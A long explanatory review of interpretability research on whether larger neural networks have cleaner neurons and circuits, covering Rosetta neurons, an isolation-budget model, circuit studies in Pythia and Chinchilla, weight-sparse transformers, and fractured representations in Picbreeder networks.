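For language models, they measured how much each neuron's output pushes the model towards or away from each token in the vocabulary. They then calculated the excess kurtosis of these effects, which is high when a few values are extreme and zero for a bell curve. A neuron that promoted 50 tokens equally and had no effect on 50,000 others would score nearly 1,000. The average score of Rosetta neurons rose with model size in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, while the average for the other neurons stayed near zero.

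Image models have no vocabulary, so the team showed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most strongly activated a neuron, with maps of where in each image the neuron was active. GPT-5.4 then judged whether a single visual feature explained all 20. As the image models grew, it answered yes for more of the Rosetta neurons and fewer of the others.

To check these judgements, the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron. It was right 79% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. The test was fairly easy, since five of the images activated the neuron strongly and the other five came from the bottom half of its range.

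The same divergence also appeared in Pythia and OpenCLIP when measured by the kurtosis of the neurons' own activations. Rosetta neurons also mattered more for performance. In Pythia-160M, setting 2,672 of them (about 7% of the model's neurons) to zero sharply worsened predictions. Zeroing the same number of other neurons in the same layers did much less damage.

The subjects of the text that activates Rosetta neurons also changed with model size. The team compared the mix of subjects in the 20 passages that most strongly activated each neuron with the mix in the whole text collection. In larger Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, code and mathematics were increasingly overrepresented in these passages, while the share of general prose and conversation fell. Random samples of other neurons showed no consistent shift. The change in Rosetta neurons is unlikely to be just an effect of larger models seeing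 more code, because every Pythia model trained on the same mix of text.

### One neuron as a JavaScript detector

To test how selective a single neuron could be, Dravid and colleagues used one from Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript from a collection of functions in six programming languages. They chose the neuron based on its activations on the Pile, then ranked all the functions by its average activation. They kept the top functions, up to the total length of the real JavaScript examples.

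The Rosetta neuron had an F1 score of 0.98. A non-Rosetta neuron from the same layer, selected in the same way, scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 from random selection. In the Pile, the passages that most activated the non-Rosetta neuron had looked like JavaScript, but in the code collection it also responded strongly to PHP, another web language. A neuron's strongest activations can therefore give a misleading picture of what it does.

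The researchers then trained GPT-2 further on the code each method had selected and measured its perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, on new JavaScript. Training on the Rosetta neuron's selection reduced perplexity from 6.73 to 3.02, almost the same as training on the true JavaScript examples (3.01). The other neuron's selection gave 3.23, and a random selection gave 3.59.

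The result is striking for a single neuron, but the comparison covers only one neuron of each kind and one programming language. Pythia-6.9B also scored 0.98 when asked to name the language of each function. The neuron was faster, because it sits halfway through the network and the later layers don't have to run. The test doesn't show that Pythia depends on this neuron to write or predict JavaScript.

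### A budget for isolating features

To explain both findings, Dravid and colleagues propose a model in which features compete for clean neurons. They rank the features by importance, meaning how much each helps to reduce the loss, and assume that importance follows a power law:

w_r ∝ r^−b, with b greater than 1

where r is the feature's rank. Each feature also has an isolation score, s_r. This is the variance that the feature contributes to its best neuron, divided by the variance from everything else, including other features and noise. At s = 3, the feature accounts for three quarters of the neuron's variance.

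The network then divides up its isolation to maximise

Σ w_r log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

The logarithm comes from treating the neuron as a noisy measurement of the feature. The cleaner the measurement is, the less an improvement adds, so the first unit of isolation adds about 70 times as much as the 101st. The budget grows in proportion to the number of neurons, N, because each neuron's activation has limited variance on average and always some noise. The constant κ sets the budget per neuron.

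An extra bit of isolation for feature r is worth w_r/(1 + s_r). At the optimum, this value must be the same for every feature that has any isolation, because otherwise moving some isolation from one feature to another would help. It follows that 1 + s_r is proportional to r^−b, down to some last rank r₀ at which isolation reaches zero:

s_r = (r₀/r)^b − 1 for r up to r₀, and s_r = 0 after that

These scores sum to approximately r₀^b/(b − 1) when r₀ is large. The sum must equal the budget κN, so r₀ grows as N^(1/b). If two models can match only features with an isolation of at least τ, the last feature they can match has rank r₀(1 + τ)^(−1/b). The number of Rosetta neurons therefore also grows as N^(1/b), which is slower than N because b is greater than 1.

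The arithmetic is simplest for b = 2. With κ = 1 and summation approximated by an integral, r₀ is √N + 1. For a matching threshold of 3, the model predicts:

| | 10,000 neurons | 40,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Features with any isolation | 101 | 201 |
| Features clean enough to match | 50 | 100 |
| Isolation of the 10th feature | 101 | 403 |
| Isolation of the 150th feature | 0 | 0.8 |

Quadrupling the number of neurons doubles the number of matches. The 10th feature, which was already well isolated, becomes four times more so, while the 150th becomes slightly isolated for the first time.

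The other neurons stay mixed because, under the model's assumptions, a network always represents more features than it has neurons, as in strong superposition. A network with 40,000 neurons isolates only 201 features to any degree and spreads the rest thinly over many neurons. Two networks mix these features differently, so the mixed neurons rarely match. If a feature has isolation s in both networks, the correlation between its best neurons is about s/(1 + s), which is 0.75 at s = 3 and 0.09 at s = 0.1.

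This is close to a mathematical version of the capacity argument, since extra neurons make existing features cleaner. But the extra neurons are also used to represent new features, and most neurons still mix several features however large the network becomes.

The model does not predict the exponent, because nobody has measured b independently. The observed exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 require b to be between about 1.4 and 2. The model also assumes that features always outnumber neurons. Dravid and colleagues ran simulations in which the matching procedure recovered the predicted exponents, but they had built the predicted isolation scores into the artificial neurons. The simulations therefore test the procedure, not whether real networks allocate isolation in this way.

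### How much of the polarization comes from matching?

Matching neurons between networks of any size tends to select those that respond to a single feature, because a neuron that mixes features in a way particular to its network has no close match elsewhere. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) scored neurons in four vision models using an automated interpretability measure that earlier researchers had developed for image units. In every comparison, neurons with higher scores had closer matches in the other model. The relationship was weaker in three small language models.

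A gap between Rosetta neurons and the rest is therefore expected, but polarization also requires the gap to widen with size. Part of the widening could come from stricter selection. In the Pythia comparison, the share of matched neurons fell from 17% to 5%. Suppose that neurons' selectivity follows the same bell curve in both models and that matching picks the most selective ones. The top 17% average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and the top 5% average 2.0, so Rosetta neurons would seem to become more selective even though the neurons as a whole had not changed.

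If stricter selection were the whole explanation, the average of the unmatched neurons would rise slightly with size, because matching would remove fewer of the best ones. In the image models, however, GPT-5.4 identified fewer single-feature neurons among the unmatched ones as size increased, so selection can't fully explain those results. The language results are less decisive because the unmatched neurons stayed near zero at every size. Comparing the same fraction of neurons at each size, such as the best-matched 5%, would help separate the two explanations.

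The measures of selectivity are also indirect. Dravid and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to cats and dogs, which has one meaning if we think of mammals and two if we think of species. Vocabulary kurtosis has a similar problem, because a neuron that responds only to French text might slightly promote thousands of French words, and it would then score lower than one that promotes a handful of tokens. The team therefore treats the measures as evidence about trends in populations of neurons, not as a test of whether any particular neuron has a single meaning.

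Redundancy could also affect the counts. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons often had near-duplicates in the same model. If two networks each have five near-copies of a neuron, one-to-one matching can produce at most five pairs, and fewer if several copies have the same best partner. Greater redundancy in larger models would lower the share of Rosetta neurons even if the models had just as many selective neurons. Redundancy probably isn't the main cause of the falling share, because Dravid and colleagues found similar exponents when they let each neuron have several candidate partners.

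### Order that neuron matching cannot detect

The share of Rosetta neurons measures only the localisation that recurs in other networks. Features that have separate directions but don't line up with the neuron axes would rarely produce matches. Dravid and colleagues acknowledge that circuits, attention heads and subspaces may carry shared structure that their method doesn't find. Other kinds of order could therefore be growing even as the share of Rosetta neurons falls.

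Researchers could look for shared directions by matching SAE features instead of neurons, but the features an SAE learns depend partly on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on the same feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. Just 30% of the features were shared. So if SAEs trained on two different models learned different features, we could not tell how much of the difference came from the models.

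DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, is an exception to the power law, with no clear growth in the number of Rosetta neurons as model size increases. Its training adds a constraint that keeps intermediate representations similar to those from earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how features are arranged on neurons. If so, the relation between size and shared neurons depends on how the models are trained.

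### The missing account of training

The isolation budget describes the best possible allocation, but gradient descent adjusts weights without explicitly dividing a budget. Dravid and colleagues consider it an important next step to derive the allocation from training.

Zhou and Klindt prove a related result, also about optimal solutions, for data generated by independent underlying variables. If a network has exactly as many neurons as there are variables, cannot have negative activations and keeps its total activity low, each neuron represents exactly one variable at the optimum. The proof covers networks with just enough neurons to represent every variable, whereas the isolation budget assumes that there are never enough.

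In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) come closer to explaining what happens in training. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on artificial data in 25 clusters, each with its own rule for the correct output. The networks received no cluster labels, but many neurons specialised, meaning their weights lined up with the position and rule of a single cluster. With ReLU, 16% of the neurons in use specialised, and about two thirds of these had more than half their activity on inputs from their own cluster. With SwiGLU, an activation function common in current language models, 58% of the neurons in use specialised, but the network used only about 250 neurons, compared with nearly 3,900 with ReLU. Neurons with randomly oriented weights showed no specialisation.

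Abedsoltan and colleagues also analyse how specialisation arises in simplified settings. They show that ordinary training can produce selective neurons when the data falls into separate groups, and that the number of these neurons depends heavily on the activation function. Their specialisation figures come from networks of a single width, so they can't be used to estimate a growth rate to compare with the exponents of 0.5 to 0.7.

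## Separable circuits and skills

Counting matched neurons can't detect a computation that many neurons carry out together, so it leaves open the capacity argument's last premise, that separate features lead to clean circuits. A circuit can be clean in at least three ways:

- Sufficiency: a small part of the network can do the task while the rest is switched off or fed the wrong input.
- Selectivity: removing that part harms the task and leaves other tasks alone.
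- Recurrence: networks of other sizes do the task with the same kinds of parts, arranged in the same way.

A circuit can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose a network has 100 components, task A needs components 1 to 10, and task B needs components 6 to 15. Both circuits are small and sufficient, but removing A's circuit also removes half of B's. Removing a circuit can even leave performance unchanged if other components take over its function.

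### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

Early circuit studies used small language models, such as the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the same techniques on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which is about 600 times larger.

Lieberum and colleagues studied only how a model answering multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark produces the matching letter once it has worked out which answer is right. Smaller models in the Chinchilla family can't do this. When they had to give the letter, the models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, no better than guessing, while the largest scored 68%. So there was no smaller version of the circuit to compare. The researchers suspect that the skill appears late because multiple-choice questions are rare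 in the training data, not because it is hard to learn.

Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with an MLP and 64 attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. That makes 5,200 components. The score for each possible next token is the sum of their contributions, apart from a normalising factor, so the researchers could calculate how much each component favoured the correct letter over the other three. Fewer than 1% of the components (45) supplied 80% of the total positive contribution.

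The researchers then tested these 45 components by activation patching. They ran the model on one question but replaced the components' outputs with those from a second question that had a different correct letter. The model usually gave the second question's letter, with most of its usual accuracy.

The 45 components are sufficient only in a limited sense, because they deliver the answer but do not include the components that determine it. Lieberum and colleagues traced a few of the latter, including a head in layer 24 that moves information from the text of the correct answer to the end of the prompt. They did not try to find where the model retrieves the facts.

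The circuit was also easier to locate than to describe. An attention head forms a query at the current token and a key at each earlier token, and it reads mostly from tokens whose keys match the query. In the heads that pick out the correct letter, the researchers could compress queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance. They guessed that the three dimensions encoded "nth item in a list". But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, these heads seemed to contribute nothing, and the model did the task badly. So what these heads represent is partly general and partly specific to the usual four letters.

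### The same circuits at different sizes

To compare circuits across model sizes, researchers need tasks that small models can do too. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) uses four. In one, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In the others, it should match a pronoun to a name, match a verb to its subject, or complete a date range with a later year.

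The team extracted circuits from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points in training. They scored every connection between attention heads and MLPs by estimating how much performance on the task would drop if that connection carried information from a misleading prompt. The circuit was the smallest set of high-scoring connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

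For the task with John and Mary, the algorithm was much the same at every size from 160 million parameters up. Some heads detect that a name has appeared twice, others use this to steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. The share of the relevant effect that went through each step was generally above 50%, and it was above 70% for the heads that directly produce the answer. The circuits differed slightly between sizes, and the 160-million-parameter model's circuit lacked one type of head that the larger models used.

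The attention heads that performed each function changed during training. In Pythia-160M, one head began copying names after 4 billion tokens and stopped at 30 billion, while performance on the task held steady. Another head, which finds the next item in a sequence, stopped doing this late in training, just as a different head started. In the larger models, the set of heads in each circuit changed less.

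Circuits also tended to have more components in larger models. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.9 for the date task, 0.72 for the tasks with names and verbs, and 0.6 for pronouns. With at most six model sizes, only the 0.9 correlation is clearly more than chance. Component counts also don't measure a circuit's share of the network. Pythia-70M has 54 heads and MLPs and Pythia-2.8B has 1,056, so a circuit could have several times as many components in the larger model and still occupy a smaller fraction of it. That circuit would be more localised relative to the network, but a person trying to understand it would have more components to analyse.

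This is good evidence of recurrence but weak evidence about everything else. The units were whole attention heads and MLPs, and two tasks can use the same MLP in quite different ways. The experiments tested whether a circuit was enough for its own task, not whether the model could still do other tasks without it. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks, which small models can't do, can be solved by more algorithms and might show different trends.

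They take their results as some support for the quantization model of scaling, because models of different sizes learned each task after roughly the same number of training tokens. That fits the idea that how often a skill appears in the data determines when a network learns it, but it doesn't show whether each skill has its own place in the network.

### Skills that build on other skills

Michaud, the lead author of the quantization model, later dropped its assumption that skills are independent. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) introduces an artificial task in which some skills depend on simpler ones.

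The input contains 64 bits, of which 16 matter, in four groups of four. In a simple subtask, the network determines whether the number of ones in a single group is odd or even. In the composite subtask, it does the same for all 16 bits. If the groups contain 3, 2, 1 and 4 ones, their results are odd, even, odd and even. Two groups are odd, so the total, 10, is even. A network that can already determine the result for each group only has to combine four results, whereas a network starting from scratch has to find a pattern across all 16 bits.

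When the researchers trained 40 networks on the simple and composite subtasks together, 27 learned the composite one within 2 billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite subtask alone learned it. Depth also helped, because a second hidden layer can combine what the first has computed. With only one hidden layer, 19 of 40 networks learned the composite subtask, and they took much longer.

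Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that people do train specialised systems on specialised data, such as those in self-driving cars. Still, the task is a clear example of a skill whose difficulty depends on what else the network has learned, and the quantization model doesn't allow for that dependence.

### Pruning a network down to one skill

If each skill had its own neurons, it would be easy to turn a general network into a specialist by deleting the neurons for the unwanted skills. Michaud and colleagues tried to do this with networks that had learned two composite skills, each built from three simple ones, by keeping one composite skill and removing the other. They temporarily deleted each neuron in turn to measure how much the loss on the wanted skill changed, then permanently removed neurons, starting with those that changed the loss least.

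Performance on the wanted skill usually fell quickly. A thousand more training steps on that skill could restore it, far too few to learn it from scratch, which suggests that much of the mechanism had survived. But even in networks pruned as far as the wanted skill allowed, a little retraining could often partly restore the unwanted skill too, because the two skills were entangled. How entangled they were depended on the random starting weights, and in some networks the unwanted skill disappeared for good.

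This changed when the researchers trained a network further on the wanted skill while penalising the total size of each neuron's weights, which pushes whole neurons towards zero. They could then prune more aggressively, and retraining no longer recovered the other skill. So these networks could hold the wanted skill in fewer neurons, but ordinary training had not pushed them to do so.

The team also pruned a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B, while trying to preserve its ability to predict Python code. If that ability belonged to a particular set of neurons, keeping the neurons that mattered most for Python should work better than keeping random ones. After a moderate amount of further training, the two methods performed equally well.

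Some neurons respond to a single programming language, like the JavaScript detector in Pythia-6.9B. A model can have such a neuron without having a separate circuit for predicting code in that language. Detecting a language is a much smaller task than predicting code in it, which also draws on English, arithmetic and general knowledge of how programs work.

Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their pruning method was simple, and they can't rule out that a more sophisticated one would separate the skills. For the language model, they used a quick estimate of each neuron's importance, which correlated only moderately with the effect of deleting it. The further training could also have hidden an early advantage for the better-chosen neurons. Deleting neurons only tests whether skills line up with neurons, so two skills could use perpendicular directions in the same layer without interfering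 and still look entangled.

A network can learn skills in discrete steps and still store them in overlapping components, so these results are compatible with theories that treat skills as units and explain the smooth loss curve as the sum of many sudden improvements. But they cast doubt on the assumption that each skill takes a fixed number of parameters. If new skills can reuse parts of old ones, each needs fewer parameters, and the number of skills might grow with the parameter count N as N^1.2, say, instead of N. An excess loss that falls as N^−a would then fall as N^(−1.2a). With a = 0.5, doubling the parameters would remove 34% of the excess loss instead of 29%. The exponent depends on both how often skills are needed and how much they share, and these two effects can't be separated using a loss curve alone.

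### Forcing most weights to be zero

OpenAI researchers have made circuits smaller by changing how they train the network. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, described transformers in which nearly all the weights are exactly zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The constraint tightened gradually over the first half of training, until only about one weight in a thousand was left in the sparsest models. (Networks whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1 also contain exact zeros, but nothing forces zeros to dominate to this degree.)

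In a network with sparse weights, each neuron has only a few connections, so the network can't spread a feature over hundreds of neurons, which would take hundreds of connections. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a forum comment, Gao calls weight sparsity a very straightforward way to guarantee sparse interactions, but says it comes at "a terrible cost" in training.

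The models learned to predict Python code, and the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks to test them. For each task they searched for a circuit, the smallest set of nodes that would keep the loss below a target while every other node was held at its average activation. A node is much smaller than an attention head. It can be a single neuron, one channel inside a head, or one coordinate that a layer reads or writes.

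In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the output.

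Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Deleting a circuit's nodes from the full model badly damaged performance on the task, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient. A circuit is selective only if deleting it also leaves performance on other tasks intact.

The factor of 16 needs careful interpretation because Gao and colleagues measured size by counting connections. Forty neurons that take input from forty others have 1,600 connections in a dense model, but only about 16 if one weight in a hundred is nonzero. A sparse model's circuits would therefore have fewer connections even if they involved just as many neurons.

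### When extra width does make circuits cleaner

Gao and colleagues also varied the size of their models. When they widened a model but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, its loss fell and its circuits shrank, which looks a lot like what the capacity argument predicts. Forcing more weights to zero in a model of fixed size made circuits smaller but raised the loss. Wider models generally improved this trade-off and could reach the same loss with smaller circuits.

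Widening the models made their circuits cleaner, but this result depends on the limit on connections. If a layer gets twice as many neurons and the same number of connections, each neuron has half as many connections on average. In an ordinary dense network, each neuron connects to every coordinate of the hidden state, so widening the network gives each neuron more connections.

More training data, by contrast, generally made the circuits larger even as it lowered the loss. A lower loss therefore does not guarantee simpler circuits, at least in these models.

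Concepts were still spread over several nodes that also served other functions, especially in more complicated tasks, though much less than in dense models. The researchers worked out three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models to match the abilities of leading models, but they hope to build some about as capable as GPT-3 and look for patterns that larger dense models share.

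They have an early sign that this could work. They trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, together with maps that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

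A small circuit that can do a task may not be how the model does it. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated Gao and colleagues' work with models trained on short stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, but the difference was weaker and less consistent on the third. Drori counted nodes, not connections, so the advantage does not come only from how Gao and colleagues measured size.

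Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after a sentence about a woman. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes. The larger circuit for the nonsense task is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few for a behaviour that the model doesn't have.

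Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". If the two people always have different genders, a circuit can get this right by using the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. Only the first method works when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it must mostly have used the first method. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and many of the resulting circuits got nearly all of the same-gender sentences wrong.

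Part of the problem comes from normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. Suppose 50 nodes each contribute slightly to predicting the right word, and pruning keeps five. The remaining activations are small, so normalisation amplifies them, and the five nodes can have the same effect as all 50. When Drori fixed the scaling factors at their original values, the circuits became much larger.

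Drori blames the pruning, not sparse training itself. Drori also set deleted nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than replacing them with their averages, as Gao and colleagues did, but in hindsight thinks averages might have been more faithful. The hand-checked circuits have better support. Gao and colleagues used their account of how a model counts nested brackets to predict that it would fail on long lists, because the circuit averages a signal over all the preceding text and a long list dilutes it. The unpruned model did fail in this way. But nobody has made such a check for most of the circuits behind the factor of 16.

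Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the problem by removing just one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, collected the places where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short program describing those places. To test the description, they restored the weight only where the program said it mattered. A weight passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25%. They then repeated the test on new text:

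| Model | Weights | Passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' code model | Sparse | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's story model | Sparse | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's story model | Dense | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | Dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero. Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and differ in sparsity. The sparse one has about six times the share of understandable weights. Some of this gap may arise because few weights in the dense models had a large effect on the loss, and tiny effects are hard to describe reliably. However, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found the same ordering when they compared weights with effects of similar size. Even in the sparse models, at least 85% of the nonzero weights failed the test.

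### Evidence from the largest models

Researchers at the leading AI companies have tried to reverse-engineer much larger models. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break its models into understandable components and describe how these interact, with the goal of fully explaining how the models compute. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted much of its effort from this goal to research likely to help AI safety work within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

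The shift away from complete accounts by teams with access to the largest models is only weak evidence against the capacity argument. It counts as evidence because we might expect those teams to continue if circuits became cleaner as models grew. It is weak because Lindsey gives practical reasons for the shift, such as the need to investigate misbehaviour now and the worry that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Larger models also do more things, so a complete account could get harder even if every individual circuit got cleaner.

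Circuit-tracing tools add their own uncertainty. For ordinary dense models, researchers often train cross-layer transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that imitate the model's MLPs using sparse features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests them on a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoders could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that produced the same behaviour. A circuit traced this way may therefore be simpler than the one in the model.

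In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic examples of superposition, and that most neurons are now understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, offers this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers can study a network's neurons and circuits directly, without first training another network to untangle them.

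In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum writer testingthewaters reports a Goodfire result on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward blocks. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. The remaining 8% are therefore nearly enough for one token at a time, but they can be different for every token, so the result is compatible with each neuron serving many tasks.

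In Cammarata's most striking example, almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret when researchers first studied it. After architectural improvements of the kind that became standard in later networks, 99–100% of them were, even though the model size and training data were the same.

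## Equal performance with different internal organisation

The two versions of InceptionV1 had the same size and training data but different architectures. Kumar and colleagues compared networks with the same architecture and practically the same output for every input. These networks differed considerably in how well they were organised internally, so low loss is not a sign of good internal order.

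### Two networks that draw the same skull

Each network in the comparison draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture, which is therefore a complete record of the network's behaviour. Colouring every pixel by a neuron's activation likewise shows exactly what that neuron computes. A language model has far too many possible inputs to be examined this completely.

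Half of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and picked favourites, and an evolutionary algorithm altered and combined the networks behind them to make the next generation. The networks started small and gained neurons and connections. The site set no target. In the ancestry of an image of a skull, left-right symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before the skull did.

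Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as an ordinary layered network that performs exactly the same computation. They then gave this layered architecture random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the picture. After 100,000 steps it drew a skull that looked identical to the original. They did the same for a butterfly and an apple. (Gradient descent failed on the skull network's original, sparser wiring in all three attempts, so they needed the layered version.)

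The two networks' neuron pictures looked very different. In the bred network, symmetry appeared in an early layer and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. It had only 24 distinct neuron pictures. The trained network's pictures were patchworks of irregular shapes and fine stripes, and their left and right halves did not match until the output layer.

The researchers also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the bred skull, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the bred apple, a single weight swung the stem from side to side. In the trained networks, changing a weight usually distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. Weights that changed the apple's size also changed its stem.

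### Fractured and entangled

Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because one concept is split into separate pieces that do the same job in different contexts, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. The ideal is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each concept and keeps independent concepts separate. They compare the ideal to clean software and the fractured entangled kind to a program full of copied and pasted code.

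A picture with two eyes, at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, is enough to show what fracture means. Let b(z) be a symmetric bump that is highest at z = 0 and falls to zero by z = ±0.2. These two formulas draw the same eyes:

unified: b(|x| − c), with c = 0.5

fractured: b(x − c₁) + b(x + c₂), with c₁ = c₂ = 0.5

Raising c to 0.6 moves both eyes outwards, while raising c₁ to 0.6 moves only one. Both formulas have the same loss on this picture, but only the first expresses the symmetry. If c₁ also affected the mouth, the second formula would be entangled.

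The fractured formula is perfectly localised, since each eye has its own unit. Its two parts are also separable, because removing one leaves the other eye intact. So a network's representation can be both localised and separable and still store one concept twice.

Fracture also differs from superposition. Kumar and colleagues suggest that superposition is probably a consequence of fractured, entangled circuitry. The toy models are a reason to doubt this, because the features in the octahedron overlap even though none of them is stored twice. They overlap because that lowers the loss.

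Rotating a layer's axes can make clean features look mixed, so the researchers tested in two ways whether the trained skull network would look orderly under different axes. First, they plotted each layer along its main directions of variation. This made the trained network look slightly tidier, but still far less tidy than the bred one. Second, they changed weights along random directions, which amounts to changing one weight after a random rotation. The bred network still produced sensible variations, while the trained one still produced distortions. Networks that used only ReLU were also disorganised.

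These judgements rest mainly on looking at pictures. Kumar and colleagues chose which weight changes to show, aiming to present both networks at their best, and also published the complete set.

### From a drawing to a language model

Getting from three pictures to a worry about language models takes several steps, and the evidence gets weaker along the way.

The comparison does show that a network's outputs don't determine its internal organisation, because one counterexample is enough. The same follows from algebra in linear networks. If a network computes y = W₂W₁x, replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹, for any invertible matrix A, multiplies the hidden activations by A but leaves every output unchanged. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses this separation between function and representation in deep linear networks.

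It is less clear that gradient descent generally produces disorganised networks. A network that draws one picture has nothing to generalise to. Its training data covers the whole picture, so storing the left and right halves separately doesn't increase its error. The comparison also favours the bred networks. Each target was a picture that a bred network had already drawn, which guaranteed that a tidy solution existed, and the three pictures come from a collection of thousands. People had also chosen each generation of ancestors by eye. Because people tend to like symmetry, their choices gave the bred networks guidance that a network trained only on the finished picture doesn't get.

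Kumar and colleagues accept that the history matters, but suspect that training towards a single fixed goal is a more important cause than gradient descent itself. They cite an earlier experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm was given Picbreeder images as explicit targets to reproduce, without human guidance. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals.

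Most of the evidence about large models is indirect. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace the numbers at given positions in a list but not the words at given positions in a sentence. It could draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's. Kumar and colleagues take such failures as signs that a model has separate procedures for tasks that a single procedure could handle.

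Other explanations are possible. Replacing words at fixed positions often makes a sentence ungrammatical, so this task conflicts with what the model has learned about likely text, while the number task does not. The image generator may also be bad at drawing apes' hands in general.

GPT-4 answered the arithmetic question about animals correctly, but Kumar and colleagues rightly warn that this doesn't show that its counting procedures have merged into one. The network trained to draw the skull also gets every part of the image right, although its internal representation is fractured. Still, if failures are evidence of fracture, successes must be at least weak evidence against it, and the paper gives them little weight.

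Studies of models' internals are better evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of a transformer that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. The transformer kept track of the board using many narrow rules, including one that applied only when someone had just played on A4 and both B4 and C4 were occupied. Other researchers found that language models do arithmetic partly with rules of thumb that work over a limited range. Claude, for example, added 36 and 59 partly by estimating the sum from the numbers' approximate sizes. These are cases of patchwork in language models and similar networks, but we can't tell from them how common patchwork is or whether it declines with size.

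Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to impair generalisation, creativity and further learning, especially where data is scarce. Small changes to the bred network's weights produce new, plausible skulls, which gives this prediction some support. But gradient descent computes a direction that lowers the loss rather than changing weights at random, so it might find a useful direction even in a disorganised network. A more direct test would be to train both networks on a new face and compare how quickly they learn it.

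### Could more data unify a network?

Kumar and colleagues leave open whether scale would fix the problem. They imagine training a network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, and eventually trillions. At some point the network might start to use a single representation of symmetry for all skulls, which they call holistic unification, or it might become more fractured while its loss improves. They leave the experiment to future work, and they are undecided about the one real example they discuss. In one passage they say that GPT-4 seems to have unified its counting, and in another they say that better coverage of the training data could explain the same result.

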